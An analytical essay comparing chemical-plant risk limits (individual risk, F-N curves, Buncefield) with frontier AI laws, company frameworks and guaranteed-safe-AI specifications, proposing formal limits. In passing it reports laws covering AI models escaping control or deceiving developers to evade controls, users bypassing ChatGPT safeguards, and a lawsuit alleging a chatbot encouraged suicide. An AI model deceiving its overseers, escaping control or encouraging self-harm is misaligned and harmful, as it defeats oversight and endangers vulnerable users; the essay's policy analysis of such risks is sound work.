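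Two analysts assessing the same site now had little room to disagree. But van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues argued in *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (2013) that this agreement was artificial. They evaluated the method for the Hazardous Substances Council by studying one accident, the explosion of a road tanker at an LPG filling station. In this kind of explosion, called a BLEVE (boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion), the tank bursts and the liquid boils almost instantly, which can form a huge fireball.

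At a station that sells 1,000 cubic metres of gas a year, where the tankers have no heat-resistant coating, the 1-in-a-million risk contour lay 50 metres from the filling point. Raising the probability of an explosion by half moved it to 100 metres, and raising it tenfold moved it to 190 metres.

Van Xanten and colleagues had some reason to take a tenfold error seriously. They traced the Dutch failure rate for pressure vessels to three studies from 1969 to 1975, mostly of steam vessels. The 1982 Rijnmond study had cut the rate by a factor of at least ten without a thorough explanation. The manual also left out human error and collisions, on the assumption that every site had the standard safeguards.

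They also found that the method based the chance of escaping gas igniting at once on the amount released, when it really depends on what made the tank burst. A fire under the tank, for example, will always ignite the gas. The manual's stated reason for keeping the old rule was to stay as close as possible to earlier calculations.

Some choices made the risk look larger. The Dutch formula for deaths from heat gave a radius of 200 metres within which more than half the people would die, compared with 130 metres under HSE's formula and 70 metres under another in common use. Van Xanten and colleagues called the Dutch approach to heat deaths relatively pessimistic. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel, but nobody can tell from the final contour whether they do.

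They also objected that an operator got little or no credit for extra precautions, because the frequencies were fixed. The method assumed that an explosion was equally likely at a filling station and a process plant, regardless of their staff, maintenance or emergency plans.

In their own evaluation, Uijt de Haag and colleagues, whose institute, RIVM, maintained the program, agreed that the data were old, that the reasons for some choices were poorly documented, and that preventive measures were hard to value. They also feared that consistent results would lead users to treat the figures as accurate. Still, they thought the method had achieved its main purpose. Inspectors could open the input files and check a calculation, and they sometimes found that the inputs didn't match the written report. Authorities and operators also argued less.

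The defence is reasonable for a binding limit. If two similar plants got different verdicts because their consultants preferred different failure rates, the refused plant could fairly complain. But prescribing the method also made it hard to correct. Every software update required a change in the law, and somebody first had to work out how the update would affect land and buildings. Companies could propose a better model for their own site, but only two tried in five years.

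Standardisation didn't remove the need for skill either. By 2010 about 190 organisations had a licence, which required one employee to take a four-day course, but together they did only about 250 assessments a year. Uijt de Haag and colleagues reported that the quality of the work varied greatly.

Fixed national assumptions also affect comparisons between countries. Van Xanten and colleagues report that HSE used a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for a BLEVE at a fixed installation, 40 to 140 times the Dutch figure. Using HSE's frequency, someone certain to die in that explosion would have a calculated risk of a tenth of the British limit for members of the public. Using the Dutch frequency, the same person's risk would be between a fourteenth and a quarter of the Dutch limit. The two limits are therefore about equally strict for this hazard.

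### Testing models against real gas clouds

Analysts need measurements to find out whether their results are right, because comparing the results with each other only shows how far they agree. Nobody can measure a frequency of 1 in a million a year at a single plant, but researchers can release ammonia in a desert and measure how the cloud spreads.

*Jack Rabbit III*, from the British committee on the modelling of airborne pollution (ADMLC), describes a comparison of this kind, run from 2021 to 2024, in which 21 groups from Europe and North America used their models to predict the results of two sets of ammonia trials from the 1980s and 1990s. HSE (2022) reported that some predictions agreed well with the data, but that outliers widened the overall spread of predicted concentrations to a factor of between ten and a hundred. For some of the data, most models predicted too little gas far from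 the release.

That error matters especially for societal risk, because there are often more people far from a plant than near it. If the concentration falls with the square of the distance, a tenfold error in concentration changes the estimated distance to a given concentration by a factor of about three, and the area within that distance by a factor of ten. This exercise tested only how gas spreads, so it does not show how large the error in a whole QRA would be, but better software has evidently not removed the variation in results at this step.

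Comparisons of complete assessments are also hard to interpret. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, several partners calculated the risk from an imaginary hydrogen filling station. They could not easily tell which assumptions had caused their results to differ, and had to repeat the work with a short list of agreed releases.

### The accident that nobody listed

All of these comparisons concern accidents that analysts already had in mind. But at Buncefield in 2005, a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour spread into a cloud that exploded violently. Neither the fuel storage industry nor HSE had thought such an explosion credible at a petrol depot, and planning advice had assumed that the worst likely accident was a large fire.

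A QRA of the depot in 2004 would therefore probably have left out the explosion. The site-by-site QRAs that the Buncefield Board called for help only with accidents that somebody has thought of. A wider margin of error doesn't solve this, because doubling every frequency on a list adds nothing for an accident missing from the list.

A gap of this kind usually changes the F-N curve more than the risk to the most exposed person. That person's risk usually comes from small, frequent accidents, which analysts know best, so it changes less when a rare one is missing. If the analyst at the chlorine site forgot that the whole tank could fail at once, the calculated risk at the nearest house would fall only from 1.11 to 1.10 in 10,000 a year, less than 1%. But the F-N curve would stop at ten deaths instead of 100, and the ninety people in the outer ring would appear to face no risk.

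Lindhout and Reniers (2017), in *Risk validation by the regulator in Seveso companies*, suggest that incomplete lists of risks are common. Lindhout had inspected Seveso companies, which are sites under the EU's major-accident law, in the Netherlands for 13 years, and found their lists elaborate but incomplete. Some companies ignored dangers they knew about, and others had no evidence that their list was complete. This is one inspector's account, which the paper presents as observations, not as a measurement of how often lists are incomplete.

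Lindhout and Reniers point out that a regulator who approves an incomplete assessment implicitly accepts a danger that nobody is controlling. They recommend that regulators check systematically for completeness. Such a check can catch a hazard that one company has missed but others know about. It would have been less useful at Buncefield, where the whole industry shared the mistake. A formal model of an AI system's effects could also omit a hazard that the whole field has missed.

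### How regulators allow for error

The simplest safeguard is to make cautious assumptions. RIVM had begun to use the upper end of the statistical range for failure frequencies where it could, although Uijt de Haag and colleagues admit that earlier choices had not always been cautious. HSE's assumption that its hypothetical person never leaves the nearest house is also cautious.

But the effects of cautious assumptions multiply. If an analyst overstates the frequency, the size of the cloud's effect and the chance of death by a factor of five each, the risk comes out 125 times too high. Some of the land around the site may then stay empty unnecessarily. Differences in caution between analysts also make comparisons misleading, and Lauridsen and colleagues listed them among the causes of the spread.

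HSE's main safeguard, set out in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, is to expect operators to adopt established good practice whatever their calculated risk. An operator can't leave out a standard safety device by showing that the accident it prevents is very unlikely. The rule can therefore protect people against accidents that are missing from the calculation. For example, a device that stops a petrol tank from overfilling is worth having because of the risk of fire, and it would also prevent an explosion that nobody had foreseen.

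Buncefield also shows the limits of this safeguard. The tank had a gauge and a separate switch to stop the flow, and both failed. Good practice only works if somebody maintains the equipment, and a new technology may have little good practice to follow. The Dutch calculation had a related weakness, because it assumed standard precautions were in place. According to van Xanten and colleagues, the assumed maintenance and management might be absent in practice without changing the contour.

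Because HSE's numerical criteria are only guidelines, a figure just above or below a limit need not be decisive. Van Xanten and colleagues wanted Dutch authorities to move towards this approach, using the results to compare options and set priorities. They also suggested showing the probability and consequences of serious accidents separately, so that planners could see both.

They also suggested calculating with ranges instead of single figures. Suppose the best estimate of the risk at a house is half the Dutch limit, and the analyst is 95% sure that the true figure is within a factor of ten of that estimate. If the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve, the chance that the risk is over the limit is still more than one in four. The authority would then have to decide how sure it needs to be before it lets someone live there.

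## Which of the two limits do AI safety rules contain today?

Regulators of chemical sites work with frequency estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The American states that regulate the most advanced AI models, California, New York and Illinois, have avoided this difficulty by setting no limit on how often a catastrophe may happen. Their laws define a catastrophe in nearly the same way, counting the victims of a single incident, as a test of societal risk does. None of the laws limits the risk to any one person.

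### More than 50 people in one incident

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It covers "catastrophic risk", defined as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

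It applies to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Much like the tonnage of chlorine that brings a site under EU major-accident law, this threshold is fairly easy to check, but it only identifies which developers to look at.

The definition covers three kinds of incident. In the first, a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, a model acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, a model escapes the control of its developer or user.

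California's threshold can be compared with HSE's point on the F-N graph, which is 50 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California set the number of deaths but not the frequency, so a "material" risk could mean 1 in 100 a year or 1 in 100,000. The shared figure of 50 may be a coincidence. An earlier version of the bill dealt with risks of more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

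The definition isn't a limit either, because the act does not forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces such risks, including the thresholds it has chosen. The committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". It is as if HSE let each chemical company draw its own criterion line and penalised only those that broke their own rules or misled the public about them.

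The act's reporting rules do cover some harm to single victims. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and one death or injury is enough if it results from the theft of a model or from loss of control over it. The duty to report harm to single victims therefore begins only after somebody has been hurt. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, even if nobody has been hurt, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reporting duty probably doesn't cover a user harmed in an ordinary conversation with a model that hasn't been stolen and is running as its developer intended.

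New York and Illinois followed California closely. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition as California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois signed its law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template.

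As engrossed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, beginning in 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements. Those requirements do not set a maximum level of risk, so a developer could pass every audit with a model far more dangerous than its competitors'.

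### The European code and the companies' own rules

Under the EU's AI Act, safety measures for the most advanced general-purpose models must take account of both the severity and the probability of the risks, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call it a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website.

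According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code has a company compare its estimate of each risk with tiers it has fixed in advance, and the company is supposed to release the model only if every risk is acceptable. This is closer to a criterion line than anything in the American laws. But the tiers describe what a model can do, not how often it may cause harm, and each company decides what is acceptable. Fixing the tiers in advance at least stops a company from relaxing its standard after seeing the results.

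OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to both the Californian and the European rules. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This wording omits serious injuries, which California's rules also count, but the company says its definition "includes" the risks of deaths and damage, so it may be broader.

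OpenAI writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its section on accepting risk sets no maximum probability for these harms. OpenAI instead defines three tiers of capability for each hazard. In the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known threat. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a new tier, it may treat the model as having reached it. Analysts of chemical plants make similarly cautious assumptions, but this one is about what the model can do, not how likely anyone is to be killed.

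OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a stricter definition, in which "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that other safeguards deal with smaller harms. When it published the governance framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

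The Preparedness Framework justifies safeguards at its "High" level for biology on the grounds that the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks could increase significantly. It doesn't state how large the increase would have to be.

The other large developers structure their rules similarly. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, matched levels of capability to safety measures and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards when a model reaches a "critical capability level". In HSE's terms, a capability is a hazard, like a full chlorine tank. The risk also depends on who has access to the model and what barriers they face.

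| Rule | Victims in one incident | Highest acceptable frequency | Limit for any one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | None | None |
| EU code of practice | No fixed number | Company decides what risk is acceptable | None |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 killed | None | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | None | None |
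| HSE, for comparison | 50 or more killed | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year for the public |

Most of these AI safety rules specify a number of deaths per incident but no frequency, and none has an individual limit. They fall short of societal limits, which need both a number of deaths and a frequency.

### Deaths one at a time

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. That October the company estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week.

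That figure shows how many people in danger talk to the chatbot, not how many it harms. Some would have been in the same state without it, and some may have come away safer. Even if the chatbot caused deaths, those deaths would not count under the laws on catastrophic risk, because each incident would have a single victim.

Such a rule can leave out most of the deaths a model is expected to cause. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and contributes each year to the death of one in a million of them, or 100 people. Suppose the same model also gives terrorists a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of carrying out an attack that kills 100 people, for an expected toll of one death per century. The conversations contribute to 10,000 times as many deaths on average, but only the attack falls under the three state laws.

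This is the difference between the village at site Q and the scattered cottages at site R, but with far more cottages. An individual limit might also miss the deaths if the regulator applied it to the average user, whose risk is 1 in a million a year, a level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But if all 100 deaths occur among 100,000 users in acute distress, each of them has a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times HSE's limit for members of the public. To apply the limit to these users, the regulator would have to choose a hypothetical person from that group, much as HSE chooses the child who is always in the nearest house.

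The cottages are an imperfect comparison because their gas tanks fail independently, whereas every user of a chatbot talks to the same model. If an update made the model more willing to encourage despair, it could affect millions of people within days. The resulting deaths would have one cause, though they would happen in different places over several months. California's act does not define "incident", so a lawyer could argue that the deaths count as one. The argument would probably fail anyway, because bad advice to someone in distress isn't clearly one of the three kinds of conduct the act covers.

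OpenAI's frameworks have similar gaps. The governance framework has a category called "harmful manipulation", but it describes influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion. The Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if its harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". That would seem to exclude deaths that build up slowly from a fault the company could correct once it noticed, even if they eventually reached the thousands.

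Other laws protect individuals. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, mentions state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, shortly after SB 53. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and allows people injured by a violation to sue.

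Such rules resemble the good practice that HSE expects from every operator, whatever the calculated risk. Both have the advantage that nobody has to estimate a probability before installing an obvious safeguard. But a company can follow the procedure and still leave some users at high risk, and the law provides no figure that would reveal this.

The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems go a little further. As Koessler and colleagues note, they require the remaining risk to be judged acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. That judgment could include the risk to one person, but these rules also set no numerical limit on it.

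### Safer on average

A company might reply that its product does more good than harm. Manufacturers of self-driving cars often make a similar claim, proposing that a fleet is safe enough if it causes fewer deaths per mile than human drivers do. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, objects that such an average can hide a transfer of risk to people outside the cars, such as pedestrians.

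Suppose that human drivers on certain roads kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians over some distance, while self-driving cars covering the same distance kill 30 people in cars and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 100 to 70, so the fleet passes a test based on the total. But the risk doubles for pedestrians, who chose neither to buy the cars nor to ride in them.

The American nuclear goals had the same weakness because they averaged the risk over everyone within a mile. A societal limit would not help with the cars, since nearly all of these accidents kill only one person. The regulator would need to limit the risk to a hypothetical pedestrian, or at least require that no group end up worse off than before.

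For chatbots, the equivalent would be to compare the lives a model saves with the deaths it causes. A model that talked 1,000 people out of suicide and pushed 100 others towards it would have a good record by that measure. A utilitarian might accept that model until a better one was available. Hansson would object that the 100 did not consent to a trade that benefited others. The practical answer is probably to combine an individual limit with the ALARP duty, as Britain does.

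In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) reject average human performance as a standard for AI in defence. They argue that AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people, so comparing averages does little to show whether a system is safe.

### The case for borrowing numbers

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of use, and most have chosen capabilities. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked whether that was the right choice.

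A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already use such thresholds, including the British nuclear limits. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A threshold can be a single pair of likelihood and severity or several pairs, as in an F-N line.

Koessler and colleagues list several arguments for a numerical risk limit. A limit that society has agreed on would tie a company's decisions to public concern and help the company spend its safety budget consistently. It would also make it harder for managers to persuade themselves that whatever risk they face is acceptable. And it would let the company choose its safety measures, whereas a rule that names particular measures may fix them too early.

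The main argument against basing decisions directly on risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A company under pressure also has a reason to produce low estimates, and AI has so many uses that its harms are hard to weigh against its benefits. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mostly in the background. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then model how an AI system could cause harm, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold. In day-to-day decisions it would test only for those capabilities.

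Using capability thresholds in place of risk goals is close to what the American nuclear regulator did when it replaced its health goals with a frequency of damage to the reactor core, which engineers could estimate more easily. The regulator had already published its goals, though, whereas most AI companies have published only the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how much risk a threshold is supposed to allow.

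The proposal also shares a problem with F-N lines, because separate risks can each stay within their limit while adding up to an intolerable total. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If this means one extra chance in 10,000 each year, and every such weapon would kill at least 50 people, one release would carry half the risk that HSE tolerates from a single chemical works. Ten releases by different companies would add up to 1 in 1,000 a year, five times HSE's figure, even though each company had kept to its own threshold. Someone would have to set a total for the whole industry, which may be one reason why Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to define the thresholds.

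Koessler and colleagues do not separate individual from societal risk. They use "societal risks" for harm to individuals, groups or society, as opposed to a company's own business risks. They also think risk thresholds draw mainly on the principle of utility, which fits a cap on expected deaths. HSE justifies its individual limit by equity, and a regulator who relied on utility alone would have no reason to adopt one. Koessler and colleagues do allow for stricter thresholds for vulnerable groups, like those for American oil and gas facilities near schools and hospitals.

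### Who chooses between the two measures

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, do use the distinction between individual and societal risk, which they take from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Under what Starr called an individual value system, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. Under a societal one, the size of the event matters more. By their account, Starr thought that autocracies and armed forces rely too heavily on the societal system because they want to protect the regime, while democracies use a mixture of the two.

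They argue that US AI policy is moving towards the societal scale, and that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. In their view, talk of an arms race and human extinction has served to justify looser standards for military AI than engineers would accept in other dangerous technologies.

The table supports part of this, since the companies have set their own limits and every death toll in the rules concerns a large event. But Starr's link between autocracy and societal risk is weak evidence of anything undemocratic. Switzerland, a democracy, judges its chemical sites by F-N lines and has no numerical limit for individuals. The AI rules also do not really apply the societal scale, because they give no frequency. They specify the kind of disaster that is of concern but not how much precaution it warrants.

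*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys each stage of risk management, including the choice of criteria for acceptable risk, and lists unresolved problems without proposing solutions. It finds that emerging practices for frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it. It also reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A frequency limit would be of little use to such an organisation, as it was at Buncefield, where nobody had listed the explosion as a possible accident.

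### Where risk is easier to estimate

The companies have a fair case for capability thresholds when the danger is a rare catastrophe. Seven expert teams could not agree on how often a pipe would break at an ammonia plant, even though such plants are ordinary and have decades of records. An estimate of how often terrorists will succeed with a new model's help would be even less reliable. A test of whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen at least gives a result that other people can check.

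The case is much weaker for harm to individual users. Chemical engineers know small, frequent accidents best, and the same should hold for AI. A company with hundreds of millions of users can use its conversation records to count how often its model responds badly to someone in crisis. It would still have to find out what happened to those people afterwards, and whether they would have been safer without the chatbot. That requires comparison groups and access to health records, but epidemiologists routinely do similar research on medicines.

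## How could both limits be written into a formal AI safety specification?

A company can count how often its chatbot responds badly to people in crisis, but some researchers want proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in the most capable systems. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day.

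The "guaranteed safe" approach to AI has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns the possible next states with their probabilities. Where nobody can justify one set of probabilities, it returns several sets. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* calculates how well the system meets the specification according to the world model, and the system passes if the result falls within a permitted range. The guarantee can be a proof that a harmful outcome has at most a certain probability, so the risk need not be zero.

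In their definition of a guaranteed safe system, Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should encode "societal risk criteria", which the public should ideally decide on together. They describe a "societal risk curve" as the yearly frequency of harmful events of given sizes, which is the F-N curve if size is measured in deaths. The definition doesn't mention a limit on the risk to any one person.

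The paper doesn't call for an individual risk limit, but it doesn't exclude one either. One of its examples is a rule that an AI system must never do anything that might plausibly harm a human. This rule protects individuals, but it is a total ban that few useful systems could meet. The lack of an individual risk limit matters because the definition only requires the world model to cover effects relevant to the specification. If the specification leaves out individual risk, the modeller may leave it out too.

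### What has become of the programme

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. According to ARIA, the programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check what other AI systems do and provide quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

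The programme has since changed direction. ARIA ended its search for a team to develop machine learning for it. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity.

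Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director. In May 2026 she wrote in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement to put gatekeepers in front of powerful AI had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Since September 2026, ARIA has been inviting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties.

A proof that a firewall has no exploitable bug does not directly establish anything about deaths, but it could support one step in a longer argument about, for example, attacks on a power grid. Ammann still wants specifications that cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. Whether such a cap limits individual or societal risk depends on the chosen outcome. Ammann treats the choice of acceptable risk levels as an open problem and wants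 ways for the people affected to deliberate over it.

### The two limits as formulas

Neither Dalrymple and colleagues nor Ammann writes out the two limits. The formulas, checks and worked examples from here on are new, except where a source is named. They apply the limits for chemical sites to the guaranteed safe AI framework.

Let *a* be the individual limit and C(*n*) the height of the criterion line at *n* deaths. A specification that contains both limits requires that:

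for every person *i*, P(the AI system kills *i* within a year) ≤ *a*

for every number *n*, P(one event caused by the system kills *n* or more people within a year) ≤ C(*n*)

If the world model returns several sets of probabilities, both conditions must hold for every set. The societal condition uses a probability instead of the frequency used in an F-N curve. This difference matters only for common events, for which the specification should cap the expected number of events.

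Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing specifications in a probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what may happen over time and how likely it is. One such language is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). If the world model advances one day at a time, the two limits become:

P≤*a* [ ◇≤365 dead(*i*) ]

P≤C(*n*) [ ◇≤365 toll ≥ *n* ]

The diamond means "at some point", and the number beside it is the time allowed in days. The top line therefore limits the probability that person *i* is dead because of the system at some point in the next 365 days. In the other line, *toll* is the number of deaths in the worst single event so far.

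The verifier should check both limits on fixed dates. If they had to hold at every future moment, no system that could ever kill anyone would pass, because someone who has just died has a probability of 1 of being dead within the year. Someone standing next to a leaking tank would also have a risk of death far above any yearly limit for a few minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one, which would suit a yearly limit.

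A fixed period also creates a loophole, because an AI system that searches for the most profitable plan within its limits might choose one that causes deaths after the year ends. The specification should therefore count every death that the year's actions cause, whenever it happens. British nuclear regulators do something similar when they count cancer deaths that occur years after an accident.

Death is easier to define than harm. Dalrymple and colleagues tentatively define an event as harming someone if it leaves them worse off than some default, and a different event would have left them better off. They concede that building this definition into a complex world model would be a challenge. But a limit on deaths alone might push a system towards plans that maim people instead. They warn of this general problem, Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops working once somebody optimises for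 it. Counting serious injuries, as California's law does, would remove the most obvious way round the limit.

The specification must also separate deaths that the system causes from those that would have happened anyway. It could count every death the system causes, or only the increase in each person's total risk. If an AI system that sets insulin doses adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 but removes one of 5 in 100,000, its user's total risk falls by 4 in 100,000. Letting a benefit offset a harm seems reasonable for the same person but much less so across different people, for the reasons Hansson gives about the polluting factory, so the verifier must make the comparison one person at a time.

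Both formulas set limits that a system can fully meet. Dalrymple and colleagues want this, because a system that has fully met its specification has no reason to keep optimising for it. An instruction to minimise expected deaths, which Evans and Verlander recommend to regulators, has no such stopping point, and neither does the ALARP duty. These two requirements fit better as instructions to the people who choose between systems that already meet both limits.

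### Checking a whole curve at a few points

The societal limit contains a separate condition for every possible number of deaths, up to about 8 billion. A verifier can cover them all with a few checks, because neither the F-N curve nor the criterion line ever rises. Choose a grid of death tolls, *n*₁ < *n*₂ < *n*₃ and so on, and require at each grid point that:

F(*n*ⱼ) ≤ C(*n*ⱼ₊₁)

The curve at one grid point must be no higher than the line at the *next* one. For any *n* between the two points, this gives:

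F(*n*) ≤ F(*n*ⱼ) ≤ C(*n*ⱼ₊₁) ≤ C(*n*)

The curve therefore stays below the line at every number between grid points. If the last grid point is at least the population size, the checks cover every possible event.

The imaginary chlorine site's F-N curve is below Hong Kong's upper line, which is 1 in 1,000 a year at one death and falls with a slope of −1. But on a grid of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, the site fails the check at one death, because F(1) is 1.11 in 10,000 and the line at ten deaths is only 1 in 10,000. On a grid that doubles each time, F(1) only has to be below the line at two deaths, which is 5 in 10,000. The site passes that check and the six others needed to reach 128 deaths.

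A failed check on a coarse grid is therefore inconclusive, and the verifier should try a finer one. If each grid point is double the last, the check can wrongly fail a curve only if the curve is within a factor of two of a line with a slope of −1. For the Dutch slope of −2, the curve must be within a factor of four of the line. Covering the range from 50 deaths to 8 billion takes 28 checks on a doubling grid. A grid that rises by 10% at each step takes 199 checks, but loses only 10% of the allowance on a slope of −1.

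The same method works if the verifier can't calculate F exactly but can prove an upper bound on it. Each check then compares the bound with the line.

The individual limit needs a different shortcut, since a verifier can't easily write one formula for each of 8 billion people. It can sort people into groups and check the most exposed person in each, as HSE does with its hypothetical persons. Someone must then show that no real person in the group is more exposed than the hypothetical one.

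### What the world model must represent

A limit on each group's average risk may not protect everyone in the group. Suppose a world model divides a city into cells of 1,000 people and calculates an average risk of 1 in a million for one cell. Two people in that cell could each have a risk of 1 in 2,000 while the other 998 have none. Their risk is five times HSE's limit for members of the public, but the average doesn't show it. The average would have to be below 1 in a billion to guarantee, by itself, that everyone's risk is below 1 in a million.

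A world model that records only total deaths can't express the individual limit. Suppose an accident kills two people once in 10,000 years. The victims might always be the same couple in a farmhouse, or they might be any two of a million city residents. The total is the same in both cases, but each of the couple has a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, while each city resident has a risk of 1 in 5 billion.

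Separate risks for each person can't express the societal limit either. An AI system might set insulin pump doses for a million patients, each with a 1 in a million risk of dying from a pump error each year. If the pumps go wrong independently, about one patient dies each year, and the chance of ten or more deaths in a year is about 1 in 9 million.

Now suppose that the pumps never fail independently, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a faulty update reaches all of them overnight and kills one patient in every thousand. Each patient's annual risk is still 1 in a million, but about 1,000 people die together once in 1,000 years on average. A verifier given only these individual risks could not distinguish the two cases, so it would have to allow for the faulty update. To rule out such a disaster, it needs a world model that shows which deaths have a common cause, such as an update,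 a power failure or an attacker.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification. Whoever writes the specification therefore decides what the modellers have to find out. A team that began with only a societal limit might model power failures and attackers well but have no information about who is most exposed. It would then have to rebuild much of the model to add an individual limit.

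Uncertainty also affects the two limits differently. In an earlier example, a toxic cloud escapes once in 100,000 years and blows in one of ten directions, with 100 people living in each. If all ten directions are equally likely, each person has a risk of 1 in a million a year. If the modeller won't assign probabilities to the wind, the verifier has to assume, for each person separately, that the wind blows towards them, and everybody's risk becomes 1 in 100,000 a year. The societal result doesn't change, since 100 people die whichever way the wind blows.

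For AI, a terrorist's choice of target could be unknown in the same way as the wind. Suppose a model gives terrorists a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 people. If they were equally likely to strike anyone in a country of 60 million, each resident's risk would be 1 in 6 billion. If the verifier assumes nothing about the target, each resident's risk could be as high as 1 in 10,000, the most HSE allows for members of the public. An individual limit for this kind of harm is therefore hard to verify unless someone estimates who the likely victims are.

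Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same cautious method to human behaviour. The world model can list a set of things a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier checks the specification against each. HSE's child who never leaves the nearest house would be one case in that set. Including more behaviours protects more people but makes a proof harder to find.

### A billion users and no event

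The individual and societal limits used for chemical sites leave a gap when a product has a very large number of users. If a billion people use an AI system and each has a 1 in a million chance per year of being killed by it, the system kills about 1,000 people a year. Every user is within the Dutch individual limit. If the victims die one at a time, for unconnected reasons, no single event is large enough to reach a societal criterion line that starts at ten or 50 deaths.

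No chemical plant has a billion neighbours, so regulators of chemical sites seldom have to worry about this. The specification for an AI system needs a third condition, a cap on the potential loss of life (PLL):

the sum over all people *i* of P(the AI system kills *i* within a year) ≤ *L*

Standard PCTL cannot express a sum of this kind, but extensions of it can limit expected totals. An average for each group is enough here, so the world model doesn't need to represent common causes.

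| Limit | What must hold | What the world model must show |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk | Everyone's yearly risk is at most *a* | The risk to the worst-placed person in each group |
| Societal risk | F(*n*) is at most C(*n*) for every *n* | Which deaths have a common cause |
| PLL | Expected deaths a year are at most *L* | The average risk in each group, and its size |

American rules for rocket launches already limit both individual risk and overall risk to the public. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), an online post that collects such figures, lists a limit of about 1 in 10,000 per launch on the overall risk. The limit for the member of the public most at risk is 1 in a million.

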